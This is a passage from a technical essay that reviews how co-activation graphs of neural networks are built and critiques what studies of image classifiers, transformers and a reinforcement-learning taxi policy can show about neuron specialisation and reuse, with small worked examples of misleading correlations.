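# Do neurons specialise into reusable feature detectors? What co-activation graphs can and cannot show

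## What specialisation and reuse mean, and how a co-activation graph is built

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small elements called neurons (or units). A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons, but training sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out.

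One hypothesis is that training assigns different neurons or connections to general features of the input, and that later computation reuses them wherever those features matter. A network that recognises animals might have a group of neurons for fur, and its later layers might take input from that group whether the animal is a cat, a dog or a bear. If the hypothesis is false, the network might detect fur separately for each animal, or spread information about fur so widely that no group specialises in it.

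A co-activation graph is one tool for testing whether neurons specialise into reusable feature detectors. Its nodes (points) are neurons, and the weight of each edge (a link between two nodes) measures how strongly the two neurons' activations are associated over a sample of inputs. A cluster of strongly linked neurons is a candidate for the kind of group the hypothesis predicts.

### Two claims and three predictions

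The hypothesis makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. Specialisation means that different neurons or connections serve different functions. Reuse means that the same neurons or connections serve the same function in different classes, tasks or contexts. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines both for modules, meaning subsets of a network's weights. A network specialises to the extent that it uses different modules for very different functions, and it reuses modules to the extent that it uses the same module for identical functions that it has to perform more than once.

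Suppose a network receives four numbers a, b, c and d and has to output a + b and c + d. It could learn one adder and use it for both pairs, or it could learn a separate adder for each pair. In the second case, each adder is specialised but the network reuses neither. Evidence that part of a network does a specific job is therefore not evidence that the network uses that part every time it does the job.

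Csordás and colleagues defined modules by weights because two calculations can deliver their results to the same neuron through different incoming weights. The neuron is then active in both contexts, but it carries a different signal in each, and the calculations behind those signals have nothing in common. In any graph whose nodes are neurons, this case looks the same as true reuse.

Three predictions follow from the hypothesis, each with its own kind of test.

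1. *Selective response.* Some neurons should be active when a feature is present and mostly quiet when it is absent, across the whole range of inputs in which the feature occurs. Such a neuron is a feature detector. The test is to record activations on inputs with and without the feature.
2. *Groups beyond chance.* Neurons that serve one function should be active together more than chance alone would produce. The test needs a random comparison, such as random groups of the same size from the same layer, or the same network before training.
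3. *Same causal role in different contexts.* Switching a group off should damage the same function in every context that calls for it and do much less harm elsewhere. Researchers call this intervention ablation. They set the activation of a neuron or group to zero, or to its average, and see what changes in the output.

Only the causal prediction comes close to what the hypothesis asserts, and the other two can hold when it fails. Multilingual language models provide an example. One research group selected neurons that preferred a single language and reported that switching them off hurt performance in that language. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that Le and Li later intervened on neurons chosen in the same way and found that they scored close to zero on a measure of language-specific effect. The model did not need these neurons for that language in particular, even though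 they preferred it.

Ablation can also mislead in the other direction, by making a group of neurons that has a function appear to have none. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes an ideal modular network in which the overall task requires every sub-task, only one group of neurons implements each sub-task, and each group does nothing else. Removing any group from such a network would hurt performance. But if a real network has two groups that both detect fur, removing one may not change performance, because the other still detects it.

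### Why a neuron may not stand for one feature

A "feature" is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, fur or a plural ending. The term is hard to define more precisely, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any of them. The paper describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real image networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

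Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues explored one possible explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activation across several neurons, and these patterns overlap. In one of their toy networks, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When every feature was present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it represented more than two, but they interfered with each other, so one active feature looked like a faint trace of others. Researchers dispute whether superposition accounts for polysemantic neurons in real networks, as the section on the neuron that responds to cats and cars explains.

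It is still reasonable to start from neurons. Each neuron ends its calculation by applying a simple function to its own sum alone. This distinguishes individual neurons from other directions in the layer and may make features more likely to line up with them, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) found that most neurons in a middle layer of one language model took part in patterns for both topics and languages. An edge between two neurons in a co-activation graph may therefore come from one shared feature or from several, whose contributions are blended in the edge weight.

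### From inputs to edges

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) formally defined the co-activation graph in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where researchers draw "functional" brain networks by linking regions whose recorded activity rises and falls together. In that field "functional" effectively means correlational, as Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Introduction to correlation networks*, and a functional link between two regions does not imply that they are anatomically connected.

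Building the graph takes a series of choices, and each one throws something away.

The researcher runs a sample of inputs through the trained network and records the activations. Every edge in the graph depends on that sample. The graph can't show that fur detectors activate together if no picture in the sample shows fur, and its edges will mostly describe dogs if nine pictures in ten show dogs. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds each graph from a single run of the model on one picture and one prompt, correlating neurons over the tokens (words or pieces of words, and patches of the image).

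A thousand neurons have 499,500 pairwise correlations, and Masuda and colleagues warn that estimates of so many correlations are unreliable unless the inputs far outnumber the neurons.

A co-activation graph needs one number per neuron for each input. A neuron in a fully connected layer already outputs a single number. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, a neuron is a filter that slides over the picture and outputs one number for every region. Horta and colleagues average these numbers and acknowledge that this loses some spatial information. For example, a filter that outputs 10 in one region and 0 in ninety-nine others has the same average, 0.1, as a filter that outputs 0.1 everywhere, though the first may have detected an eye and the second perhaps nothing. The same problem arises in language models, where a neuron outputs one number for every position in the text.

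Researchers must also choose where in the neuron to measure. Many networks end each neuron's calculation with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Hod and colleagues measure the value before this step because they expect the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is present.

**A similarity for every pair.** The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. If $x_i^{(k)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $k$ and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over all inputs, then

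$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (x_i^{(k)}-\bar{x}_i)(x_j^{(k)}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_i^{(k)}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (x_j^{(k)}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}.$$

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two neurons' activations, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line. It does not depend on the overall size of the activations, so a neuron with small activations can correlate perfectly with one that has large activations.

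Horta and colleagues use the Spearman correlation because neurons are not linear. It replaces each activation by its rank and then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. Suppose one neuron outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs, while another outputs 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The Pearson correlation is 0.82, but the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical. Ranking discards the size of the gaps between activations, so a neuron's largest response gets the same rank whether it is far above the others or only slightly above them.

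A third option keeps only whether each neuron was on or off. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation for such yes/no data. Write $n_{11}$ for the number of inputs on which both neurons are on, $n_{00}$ for those on which both are off, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ for those on which only the first or only the second is on:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

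If two neurons are each on for 20 of 100 inputs, and on together for 16, then $\phi$ = 0.75. If two busier neurons are each on for 80 inputs, and on together for 64, then $\phi$ = 0. The second pair coincides four times as often, but two unrelated neurons that are each on 80% of the time would be expected to coincide on 64% of inputs anyway. A graph that used the plain count of coincidences as its edge weight would therefore give the second pair the stronger connection. A drawback of the phi coefficient is that someone has to choose how much activation counts as "on", and all activations above that threshold are then treated the same.

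Nearly every pair of neurons has some correlation, so the graph at this stage connects almost all of them. Horta and colleagues therefore apply a threshold, deleting all edges below 0.3. They chose this value empirically, to keep significant positive correlations without splitting the graph into separate pieces. The threshold also removes strong negative correlations, such as −0.9, though we may learn a good deal about how the network divides its work from two neurons that are reliably never active together. Hod and colleagues square the correlation instead, which keeps strong negative links but makes them indistinguishable from positive ones.

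Masuda and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to choose a threshold and that results often depend on the choice. In a language model, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found an average Pearson correlation of about 0.24 between neurons selective for the same semantic role (who did what to whom in a sentence), and about 0.10 between neurons selective for different roles. A threshold of 0.3 would remove the edge between two same-role neurons with the average correlation.

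### Communities and the modularity score

The last step is to look for communities, groups of nodes with stronger links to one another than to the rest of the graph. This requires a way to score a proposed division, and the usual one is modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

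The sum runs over the communities $c$. $L_c$ is the total weight of the edges inside community $c$, and $m$ is the total weight of all edges in the graph. $d_c$ is the sum of the total edge weights of the nodes in $c$, where each node's total includes its edges to nodes outside the community. The first term is the share of edge weight that lies inside the community. The second is the share expected there if the edges were placed at random while each node kept its total edge weight.

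Suppose four neurons a, b, c and d have three edges, with weights ab = 0.8, cd = 0.8 and bc = 0.4. The total weight is $m$ = 2. If we divide the neurons into {a, b} and {c, d}, the edge weight inside {a, b} is 0.8, so the first term is 0.8/2 = 0.4. Neuron a's edge weights sum to 0.8 and neuron b's sum to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so $d_c$ = 2 and the second term is (2/4)² = 0.25. The community contributes 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. By symmetry {c, d} contributes the same, so $Q$ = 0.3. Other divisions give a lower $Q$, such as 0 when all four neurons are in one community and −0.5 for {a, c} and {b, d}.

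For the same four neurons, the earlier choices can change $Q$ substantially even though the neural network stays the same. A threshold of 0.5 deletes the edge bc and raises $Q$ for the same division to 0.5. If the researcher instead keeps all three edges but sets every weight to 1, a common simplification, $Q$ falls to 0.17.

Fortunato and Barthélemy say that modularity values above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicate real modules, but they insist that a value has no meaning by itself. Random graphs can score very high, so the score needs a comparison with random graphs of the same size. Modularity's built-in comparison is also doubtful for correlations, because the formula assumes that edges could fall anywhere, whereas correlations constrain one another. For example, if neurons a and b each correlate at 0.9 with neuron c, a and b must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. *Configuration model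 for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) reports that ordinary community detection gives biased results on such data, and *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) had already redefined modularity with a different expectation in the second term.

No one can try every division of a large graph, so programs search for a good one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (Horta, 2023) uses the Louvain algorithm. It starts with each node in its own community, then moves nodes one at a time into whichever community raises the score most. When no move helps, it collapses each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph until the score stops rising.

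Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that this procedure can leave a community in two unconnected parts when the node that linked them moves to another community. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain communities were disconnected in this way, and up to 25% were badly connected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step before the collapse that can split each community into smaller parts, and it guarantees that every community is connected.

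Maximising modularity can merge groups that should stay separate, even with a better search, because the problem is in the score itself. Fortunato and Barthélemy imagined thirty groups of five nodes, with every node linked to all others in its group and the groups joined in a ring by single links. The natural division into thirty communities scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into fifteen pairs scores 0.888, so maximising modularity gives the wrong answer. In a large graph of neurons, a small group with a clear function could be merged into a bigger one for the same reason. Traag and colleagues describe an alternative score, the Constant Potts Model, which avoids this problem. It counts a group as a community only if the density of links inside it is at least some value γ. The researcher has to choose γ, and a higher value yields more communities.

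### Graphs made from weights or attributions

Researchers also build graphs from a network's weights instead of its activations. Hod and colleagues connect neurons in adjacent fully connected layers with edges equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. Building this graph requires no inputs, so a badly chosen sample can't distort it. But it contains no direct link between two neurons in the same layer, even if they respond identically to every input.

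*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks typically divide into such weight-based groups more cleanly than networks with random starting weights. To test whether divisions in wiring produce divisions in function, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two dense sub-networks by a limited number of links and gave them a task that required communication. The sub-networks took on separate functions only when the links were extremely few. With even a moderate number of links, their functions became entangled, although the wiring was still visibly divided in two.

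Graphs built from attributions are meant to reflect neurons' function more closely than graphs built from activations. An attribution estimates how much a neuron affected a particular output. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) multiply a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output and drop the sign. The gradient is the rate at which the (log) probability of the model's predicted next word changes as the activation changes. A neuron with activation 10 and gradient 0.001 scores 0.01, while one with activation 0.5 and gradient 2 scores 1. The first neuron would dominate "on" counts in a graph of activations, but it has little weight in a graph of attributions.

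For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues keep the five top-scoring neurons in every layer. They link two neurons when both make the list on the same prompts much more often than expected from their separate frequencies, which guards against the problem of busy neurons described above. An edge suggests that two neurons matter to the same predictions, but does not establish it, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change in activation, and switching a neuron off is often a large one. So they use the graph to choose groups of neurons to test, then ablate those groups to see whether the predictions change.

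## Co-activation graphs of three image classifiers

The co-activation graph began as a way to explain image classifiers. Horta and Mileo (2019), in *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, built graphs of trained networks and looked for the neurons that mattered most to each class. Horta and colleagues then added a deeper network and a test in which they removed neurons one at a time. In a later thesis, Horta brought these experiments together and compared the deeper network with an untrained one.

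Two of the three networks are small. One sorts images of handwritten digits and has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The other sorts images of fashion items, such as coats and sandals, and has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Horta and colleagues trained each on 60,000 images and report accuracies above 97%. They could have used designs that scored higher, but they also wanted mistakes to study. The third network, MobileNetV2, is much deeper. It classified photographs from CIFAR-10, which covers six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, with 94.43% accuracy.

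They built each graph from test images using the method in the previous section, with a threshold of 0.3, and compared neurons both within and across layers. Horta adds that many graph methods can't handle negative edge weights, which is a reason to drop the negative correlations.

The MobileNetV2 graph covers only the last step of each of the network's 19 main blocks, so it leaves out the filters inside the blocks. It still has 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges. The edges connect about 2% of the eight million possible pairs, and each neuron has roughly 92 edges on average.

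Ten nodes in each graph are the network's output neurons, one for each class. They are the only nodes whose meaning is known in advance, and Horta and colleagues interpret each community by the class outputs it contains.

### Which classes fall together

The Louvain algorithm spread the class outputs over three communities in every graph:

| Network | First community | Second community | Third community | Modularity |
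|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion items | T-shirt/top, pullover, coat, shirt | trouser, dress | sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | above 0.4 |
| Digits | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 3 | above 0.4 |
| MobileNetV2, trained | deer, dog, horse | frog, bird, cat | airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 |
| MobileNetV2, untrained | airplane, cat, dog, ship | automobile, bird | deer, frog, horse, truck | 0.22 |

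The fashion communities make sense to a person. One contains tops, another trousers and dresses, and the third shoes and bags. The digit communities have no obvious pattern, though it is hard to say which digits should go together.

In the trained MobileNetV2, the four vehicle classes form their own community. The Louvain algorithm can give different results each time, but ten runs all produced the same communities. The separation is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the ten classes were split at random into groups of three, three and four, the probability that the four vehicles would make up the group of four is 1 in 210. The division among the animals is harder to explain, since it groups the cat with the frog and the bird instead of the dog.

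Horta and colleagues then raised the resolution, a setting that controls the size of the communities, from 1.0 to 1.2. The two animal communities merged and the vehicles stayed separate. In the tool they used, a higher resolution gives fewer and larger communities. Other software can do the opposite, because a resolution setting can multiply either of the two terms in the modularity formula. Under one common convention it multiplies the expected share, so a higher value gives more and smaller communities.

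They take the merger as a sign that the graph reflects a hierarchy of meanings, with kinds of animal below animals in general. The merger is weak evidence for that, because three communities can merge into two in only three ways, one of which joins the animals.

 Both divisions also have a reported modularity of 0.489, so the score gives no reason to prefer three groups over two.

For a more useful check, Horta built a graph in the same way from a MobileNetV2 with random weights. Its modularity was 0.22, less than half that of the trained network, and all three of its communities mixed animals with vehicles. The separation of animals from vehicles therefore comes from training, not from the network's design or the photographs alone. But zero is the wrong baseline for a trained network's modularity, because similar pictures produce similar sums, so even neurons with random weights correlate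 to some extent.

Training could also separate animals from vehicles without creating any shared feature detectors. Trucks look like automobiles, so a good classifier will tend to give "truck" a fairly high output on pictures of automobiles. The two outputs would then correlate even if each depended on a separate set of hidden neurons. Grouping the ten outputs by their correlations with one another, without the hidden neurons, would show how much the hidden neurons contribute to the communities.

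### Shared neurons and mistakes

Some hidden neurons have edges to more than one class output, and these are the most natural candidates for reuse. Horta measured the overlap between each pair of classes with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of neurons with edges to both classes divided by the number with edges to at least one. If "shirt" has edges to 40 neurons and "coat" to 30, and they share 20, the coefficient is 20/50 = 0.4.

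Horta then counted how often the network mistook one class in each pair for the other. Pairs with more shared neurons tended to have more mistakes. The Spearman correlation was 0.50 for the digits and 0.66 for the fashion items.

Horta and colleagues claim more strongly that classes with many shared neurons are responsible for most of the mistakes. A rank correlation can't establish that, because it measures whether mistakes tend to rise with overlap across the 45 pairs of classes, not what share of all mistakes comes from the high-overlap pairs.

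They also suggest that further training of the shared neurons might help the network tell similar classes apart. That depends on why the neurons are shared. A neuron that responds to sleeves would probably have edges to both "shirt" and "coat", which is the kind of reuse the hypothesis predicts, and weakening it might make both classes harder to recognise. The mistakes could simply come from shirts looking like coats. To find out, someone would have to change the shared neurons and count the mistakes again.

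### Switching neurons on and off

Horta did intervene on neurons in two other experiments. In the first, Horta used the graph to find which neurons in the first fully connected layer were most correlated with each class. This layer does not connect directly to the outputs. Horta then switched on the top few neurons for a class and checked whether the network predicted that class.

With the top seven neurons on, the fashion network predicted the intended class for all ten classes. The digit network did so 80% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The edges between hidden neurons and class outputs therefore clearly carry information about what the neurons do. But the experiment tests whether neurons push the network towards a class, not which features they detect. The result would be the same whether the seven neurons that make the network predict "sandal" respond to straps, open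 toes or the overall outline of a sandal.

The second experiment used centrality, a measure of how important a node is in a graph. Horta and colleagues tried two versions. A neuron's degree is the sum of its edge weights, so a neuron has a high degree if it correlates strongly with many others. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, also takes the importance of the neighbours into account:

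$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j}\frac{A_{ij}}{D(j)}\,PR(j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $D(j)$ is the degree of neuron $j$. The sum runs over the neighbours of $i$. The damping factor $d$ is between 0 and 1, typically 0.85. The calculation starts with the same score for every neuron and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. In each round, the formula divides every neuron's score among its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights.

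The removal test then went as follows:

1. Calculate the centrality of every neuron in the graph.
2. Pick the neuron with the highest centrality.
3. Set its weights and its bias (a constant added to its sum) to zero, and delete it from the graph.
4. Measure the network's accuracy.
5. Repeat.

They also ran the procedure in reverse, removing the neurons with the lowest centrality first. In all three networks, accuracy fell sharply when they started with the highest PageRank and held up for longer when they started with the lowest. Degree gave inconsistent results. Removing high-degree neurons did more damage than removing low-degree ones in the CIFAR-10 network, but less in the fashion network. In the digit network, the order made little difference.

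This disagreement is surprising because PageRank usually stays close to degree in a graph whose edges have no direction, and the two would be exactly proportional if $d$ were 1. In the four-neuron example from the previous section, with edges ab = 0.8, bc = 0.4 and cd = 0.8, neurons a and d each have 20% of the total degree, while b and c each have 30%. With $d$ = 0.85, PageRank gives 20.5% each to a and d and 29.5% each to b and c. Horta and colleagues point out correctly that a neuron with a low degree can still have a high PageRank. But this should be uncommon in a graph with so many edges per neuron, and it doesn't readily explain why the two measures pointed in opposite directions in the fashion network.

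Neither the 2021 paper nor the thesis reports removing neurons in random order. Accuracy fell differently depending on whether the neurons with the highest or lowest PageRank were removed first, so PageRank has some relation to importance. But without a random order for comparison, we can't tell whether neurons with a high PageRank are unusually important or neurons with a low PageRank are unusually dispensable.

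The second possibility is plausible because a neuron that is off on almost every image will have few strong correlations, and removing it will barely change the classifier's output. Layers also differ in size, and losing one neuron may do more harm in a narrow layer than in a wide one. If PageRank tends to be higher in some layers than in others, the test may partly measure the effect of the layer. Removing random neurons from the same layers would control for this.

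Even with that comparison, a drop in overall accuracy wouldn't show what a neuron does. Horta and colleagues describe an experiment that would come closer, but they left it for future work. If the community that contains "sandal" has a specific function, removing its central neurons should reduce accuracy more for sandals than for coats.

### From classes to features

Horta and colleagues say it is plausible that detectors for animal parts gather in the animal community and detectors for vehicle parts in the vehicle community, but that this would need a more rigorous evaluation. Horta repeats the caveat in the thesis.

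Of the 4,012 nodes in the CIFAR-10 graph, 4,002 have no label. A neuron in the animal community might respond to fur, or it might respond to grass if the animals in the photographs often stand on grass and the vehicles don't. Either kind of neuron would correlate with the animal outputs. To tell them apart, a researcher would need pictures in which fur and grass occur separately, or labels for the parts of each picture.

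The Louvain algorithm also poses a problem because it puts every neuron in exactly one community. If a network used a neuron that detects round shapes for both wheels and eyes, this would be a clear case of reuse between vehicles and animals, but the algorithm would have to assign the neuron to one group. Horta and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with the fashion items. In their drawing of the graph, the output for "bag" lay close to the community of tops, although the algorithm had placed it with the shoes. They suggest using methods that allow communities to overlap.

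### Taxonomies, text and other graphs

Later work extended the method to more classes and other kinds of network. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues asked whether the graph contains a hierarchy of classes, in which a German shepherd is a dog and a dog is a mammal. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the much larger ImageNet.

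They turned each node of the graph into a vector, so that nodes with similar positions in the graph had similar vectors. They then kept only the vectors for the classes and repeatedly merged the two closest clusters until a single tree remained. To name the branches, they took terms from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and matched them to clusters with the score

$$F(c,t) = \frac{2N_{c,t}}{N_c+N_t}.$$

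$N_c$ is the number of classes in cluster $c$, $N_t$ is the number of classes of type $t$, and $N_{c,t}$ is the number of classes of type $t$ in cluster $c$. Suppose a cluster contains two breeds of dog and two breeds of cat, and these are the only animals in the collection. "Dog" scores 2 × 2/(4 + 2) = 0.67, while "animal" scores 2 × 4/(4 + 4) = 1, so the cluster gets the name "animal".

Finally, they compared the tree with WordNet's. A score of 1 would mean that the two trees contained the same relations. When they counted indirect relations, such as that between a German shepherd and a mammal, the best scores on ImageNet were between 0.34 and 0.46 for trained networks and 0.02 to 0.03 for an untrained one. On CIFAR-100, the trained networks scored between 0.24 and 0.40. The untrained baseline there was 0.13 in the paper but 0.03 to 0.04 in the thesis, both below the trained networks' scores.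 The highest scores came from networks with extra branches that learned to predict broader categories during training.

This is better evidence than the ten-class communities that the graph reflects similarities between classes, because it uses many more classes and an outside standard. The method still made strange errors, and Horta shows a tree from one network in which plants are a kind of amphibian. The correlation between the similarity of two classes' vectors and the number of times the network confused them was also weaker on the larger collection, at 0.12 to 0.16 on ImageNet compared with 0.24 to 0.48 on CIFAR-100. Because the method discards the hidden neurons' vectors before it builds the tree, the result shows how classes relate to one another but not which neurons detect their shared features.

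Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*. They studied text classifiers, including one based on the pre-trained model BERT, and connected the hidden units in their layers by correlation. They again found clusters of related classes, and the network again made more mistakes between classes that were similar in the graph. So the pattern isn't limited to images, but the evidence is still about classes.

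Raj and Mileo (2026), in *Towards Semantic Understanding of Graph Neural Network Layers Embedding*, studied networks whose input is a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They built a separate co-activation graph for each layer and varied the number of layers from one to four. In deeper layers, neurons sometimes became less specific to particular classes. In some cases, accuracy improved while the communities matched the classes less well. This suggests that a network can get better at its task without its neurons becoming more specialised, so high accuracy isn't evidence of specialisation.

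### A claim about reuse in a simulated taxi

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Gross and Spieker, comes closest to a direct claim about reuse. They studied a network that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated taxi, which has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They used a verification program to find the situations the taxi could get into, then built one graph from the 12 situations relevant to finishing one job and another from the 206 relevant to finishing two.

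The modularity was 0.29 for one task and 0.25 for two, and the communities in the two graphs overlapped by about 97%. The paper concludes that the same regions of the network process both tasks.

The overlap only weakly supports this. With only 12 inputs, two unrelated neurons have roughly a one in three chance of a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3, so many edges in the first graph could be noise. The two graphs also come from the same network with the same weights, and neurons with similar incoming weights will be active together in almost any situation. Gross and Spieker found similar overlaps in their other comparisons, 93% between critical and non-critical situations and 95% between two properties of a simulated cleaning robot. To interpret these figures, we would need to know how much the communities overlap in an untrained network, or for two tasks that have little in common.

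Gross and Spieker tested the graph's ranking of the network's inputs by cutting connections. For the two-job task, the inputs with the highest PageRank were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Cutting the connections from these inputs lowered the probability of finishing two jobs from 1 to 0.25, which they attribute to the taxi picking one of four destinations at random. For the one-job task, cutting the top inputs reduced the probability to zero. But they report no comparison with cutting lower-ranked inputs, and a taxi that can't read its fuel level or its passenger's destination would probably fail however the network was organised. They also didn't cut connections in the hidden communities, so co-activation is their only evidence that both tasks use the same regions.

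## Small worked networks in which correlation misleads

Gross and Spieker inferred from overlapping communities that two tasks use the same regions of a network. That kind of inference is easier to judge in networks we fully understand. The five examples below are idealised and small enough to check by hand. Every neuron is either on or off, except in the third example.

### Fur and grass in the same photographs

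Suppose one neuron detects fur and another detects grass. They have different incoming weights and neither affects the other. In a sample of 100 photographs, each neuron is on for 50, and both are on for 40, because people often photograph furry animals outdoors. That leaves 10 photographs with only fur, 10 with only grass and 40 with neither, so

$$\phi = \frac{40\times 40-10\times 10}{\sqrt{50\times 50\times 50\times 50}} = \frac{1500}{2500} = 0.6.$$

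A threshold of 0.3 would keep this edge. In a different sample of 100 photographs, with 25 for each of the four combinations, the numerator becomes 25 × 25 − 25 × 25, so $\phi$ = 0. The weights and what each neuron responds to have not changed.

More generally, if each neuron is on for half the images and both are on together for a share $q$ of all the images, then $\phi = 4q - 1$. A researcher can therefore get any value from −1 to 1 for the same two neurons by choosing the sample.

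Other fields have the same problem. Masuda and colleagues describe how two genes can seem linked because both genes' activity depends on temperature, and the people or animals sampled live at different temperatures. In neuroscience, the part of a correlation that comes from responses to stimuli is called the "signal correlation". *Incremental Mutual Information* points out that it reflects both correlations in the stimulus and similarities in the features that the neurons prefer.

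The edge between the two neurons mixes these in the same way. Two imperfect fur detectors that disagree on 20 of the 100 photographs could produce the same counts as the fur and grass detectors. The balanced sample would distinguish the two cases, because the correlation between the fur and grass detectors would fall to zero, while the two fur detectors would still correlate as long as their errors were unrelated to grass.

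### One neuron and two classes

Next, suppose that 10 of 100 pictures show tigers and another 10 show zebras. One hidden neuron is on for all 20 and off for the rest. If we treat the "tiger" output as a neuron that is on for exactly the tiger pictures, its correlation with the hidden neuron is

$$\phi = \frac{10\times 80-10\times 0}{\sqrt{20\times 80\times 10\times 90}} = \frac{800}{1200} = 0.667.$$

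The correlation with "zebra" is the same. The neuron might detect stripes, and the network could then be reusing it for both animals. Or it might respond both to orange fur, which only the tigers have in this sample, and to upright manes, which only the zebras have. It would then be polysemantic, mixing two unrelated features.

A stripe detector and a mixed neuron would have identical activations on all 100 pictures, and therefore identical edges to every other neuron in the graph. No correlation measure, threshold or community algorithm can distinguish them. Switching the neuron off wouldn't help much, since this could make both tigers and zebras harder to recognise whichever kind of neuron it is.

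We can distinguish a stripe detector from the mixed neuron by testing with pictures in which the features occur separately, such as a striped shirt, a fox and a plain horse with an upright mane. The stripe detector would respond to the shirt, and the mixed neuron would respond to the fox and the horse.

A network can mix unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks synthetic numbers as features, with no meaning in common. When the features were rare enough, the networks began to store some of them in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions.

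### Two classes in one sample

The third example uses graded activations. Half the pictures show cats and half show cars. Two neurons each have an average activation of 1 on the cats and 0 on the cars. Within each category, the two neurons vary independently, each with a variance of 0.25.

A quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 also has a variance of 0.25, so each neuron's total variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The covariance, which measures how far the two neurons vary together, is 0.25, and it comes entirely from the difference between cats and cars. The correlation over all pictures is therefore 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, but it is 0 if we look only at cats or only at cars.

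This follows from a general rule, in which $c$ is the class:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(x,y\mid c)\big]}_{\text{within classes}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathrm{E}[x\mid c],\,\mathrm{E}[y\mid c]\big)}_{\text{between classes}}.$$

To find out which part an edge comes from, a researcher can subtract each neuron's average for each class from its activations and correlate what remains. Neuroscientists do something similar. In *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels*, for example, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average response to each of 72 moving gratings, then correlated the remainders to get what they call the noise correlation.

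The comparison with the brain is inexact. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* defines noise correlation by how responses vary when the same stimulus is repeated, but a trained image classifier normally gives the same activations each time for the same picture. The variation left after subtracting the class average therefore reflects differences between pictures of the same class, such as the animal's pose or the background.

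Pooling classes can reverse the sign of a correlation. *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (Mehler and Kording, 2018) gives an example with two brain states. Neuron A is more active in one state and neuron B in the other, so they correlate negatively overall, although A excites B within each state.

Two neurons can be positively correlated within each class but negatively correlated overall. Suppose neuron A averages 1 on images of cats and 0 on images of cars, and neuron B does the opposite. Within each class, both have a variance of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.6. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 within classes and −0.25 between classes, for a total of −0.10. Each neuron's total variance is 0.5, so the overall correlation is −0.10/0.5 = −0.2. A graph that keeps only correlations above 0.3 would have no edge between A and B.

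Within-class correlation can also miss detectors for the same feature. Two fur detectors that are fully on for every cat and fully off for every car don't vary within either class, so their within-class correlation is undefined. The method works better for features that only some members of a class have, such as a collar.

### Detectors that many classes share

The fourth example concerns how general a detector is. Suppose there are ten classes with equal numbers of pictures, and a neuron is on for every picture in $k$ of the classes and off for the others. Its correlation with each of those $k$ classes is

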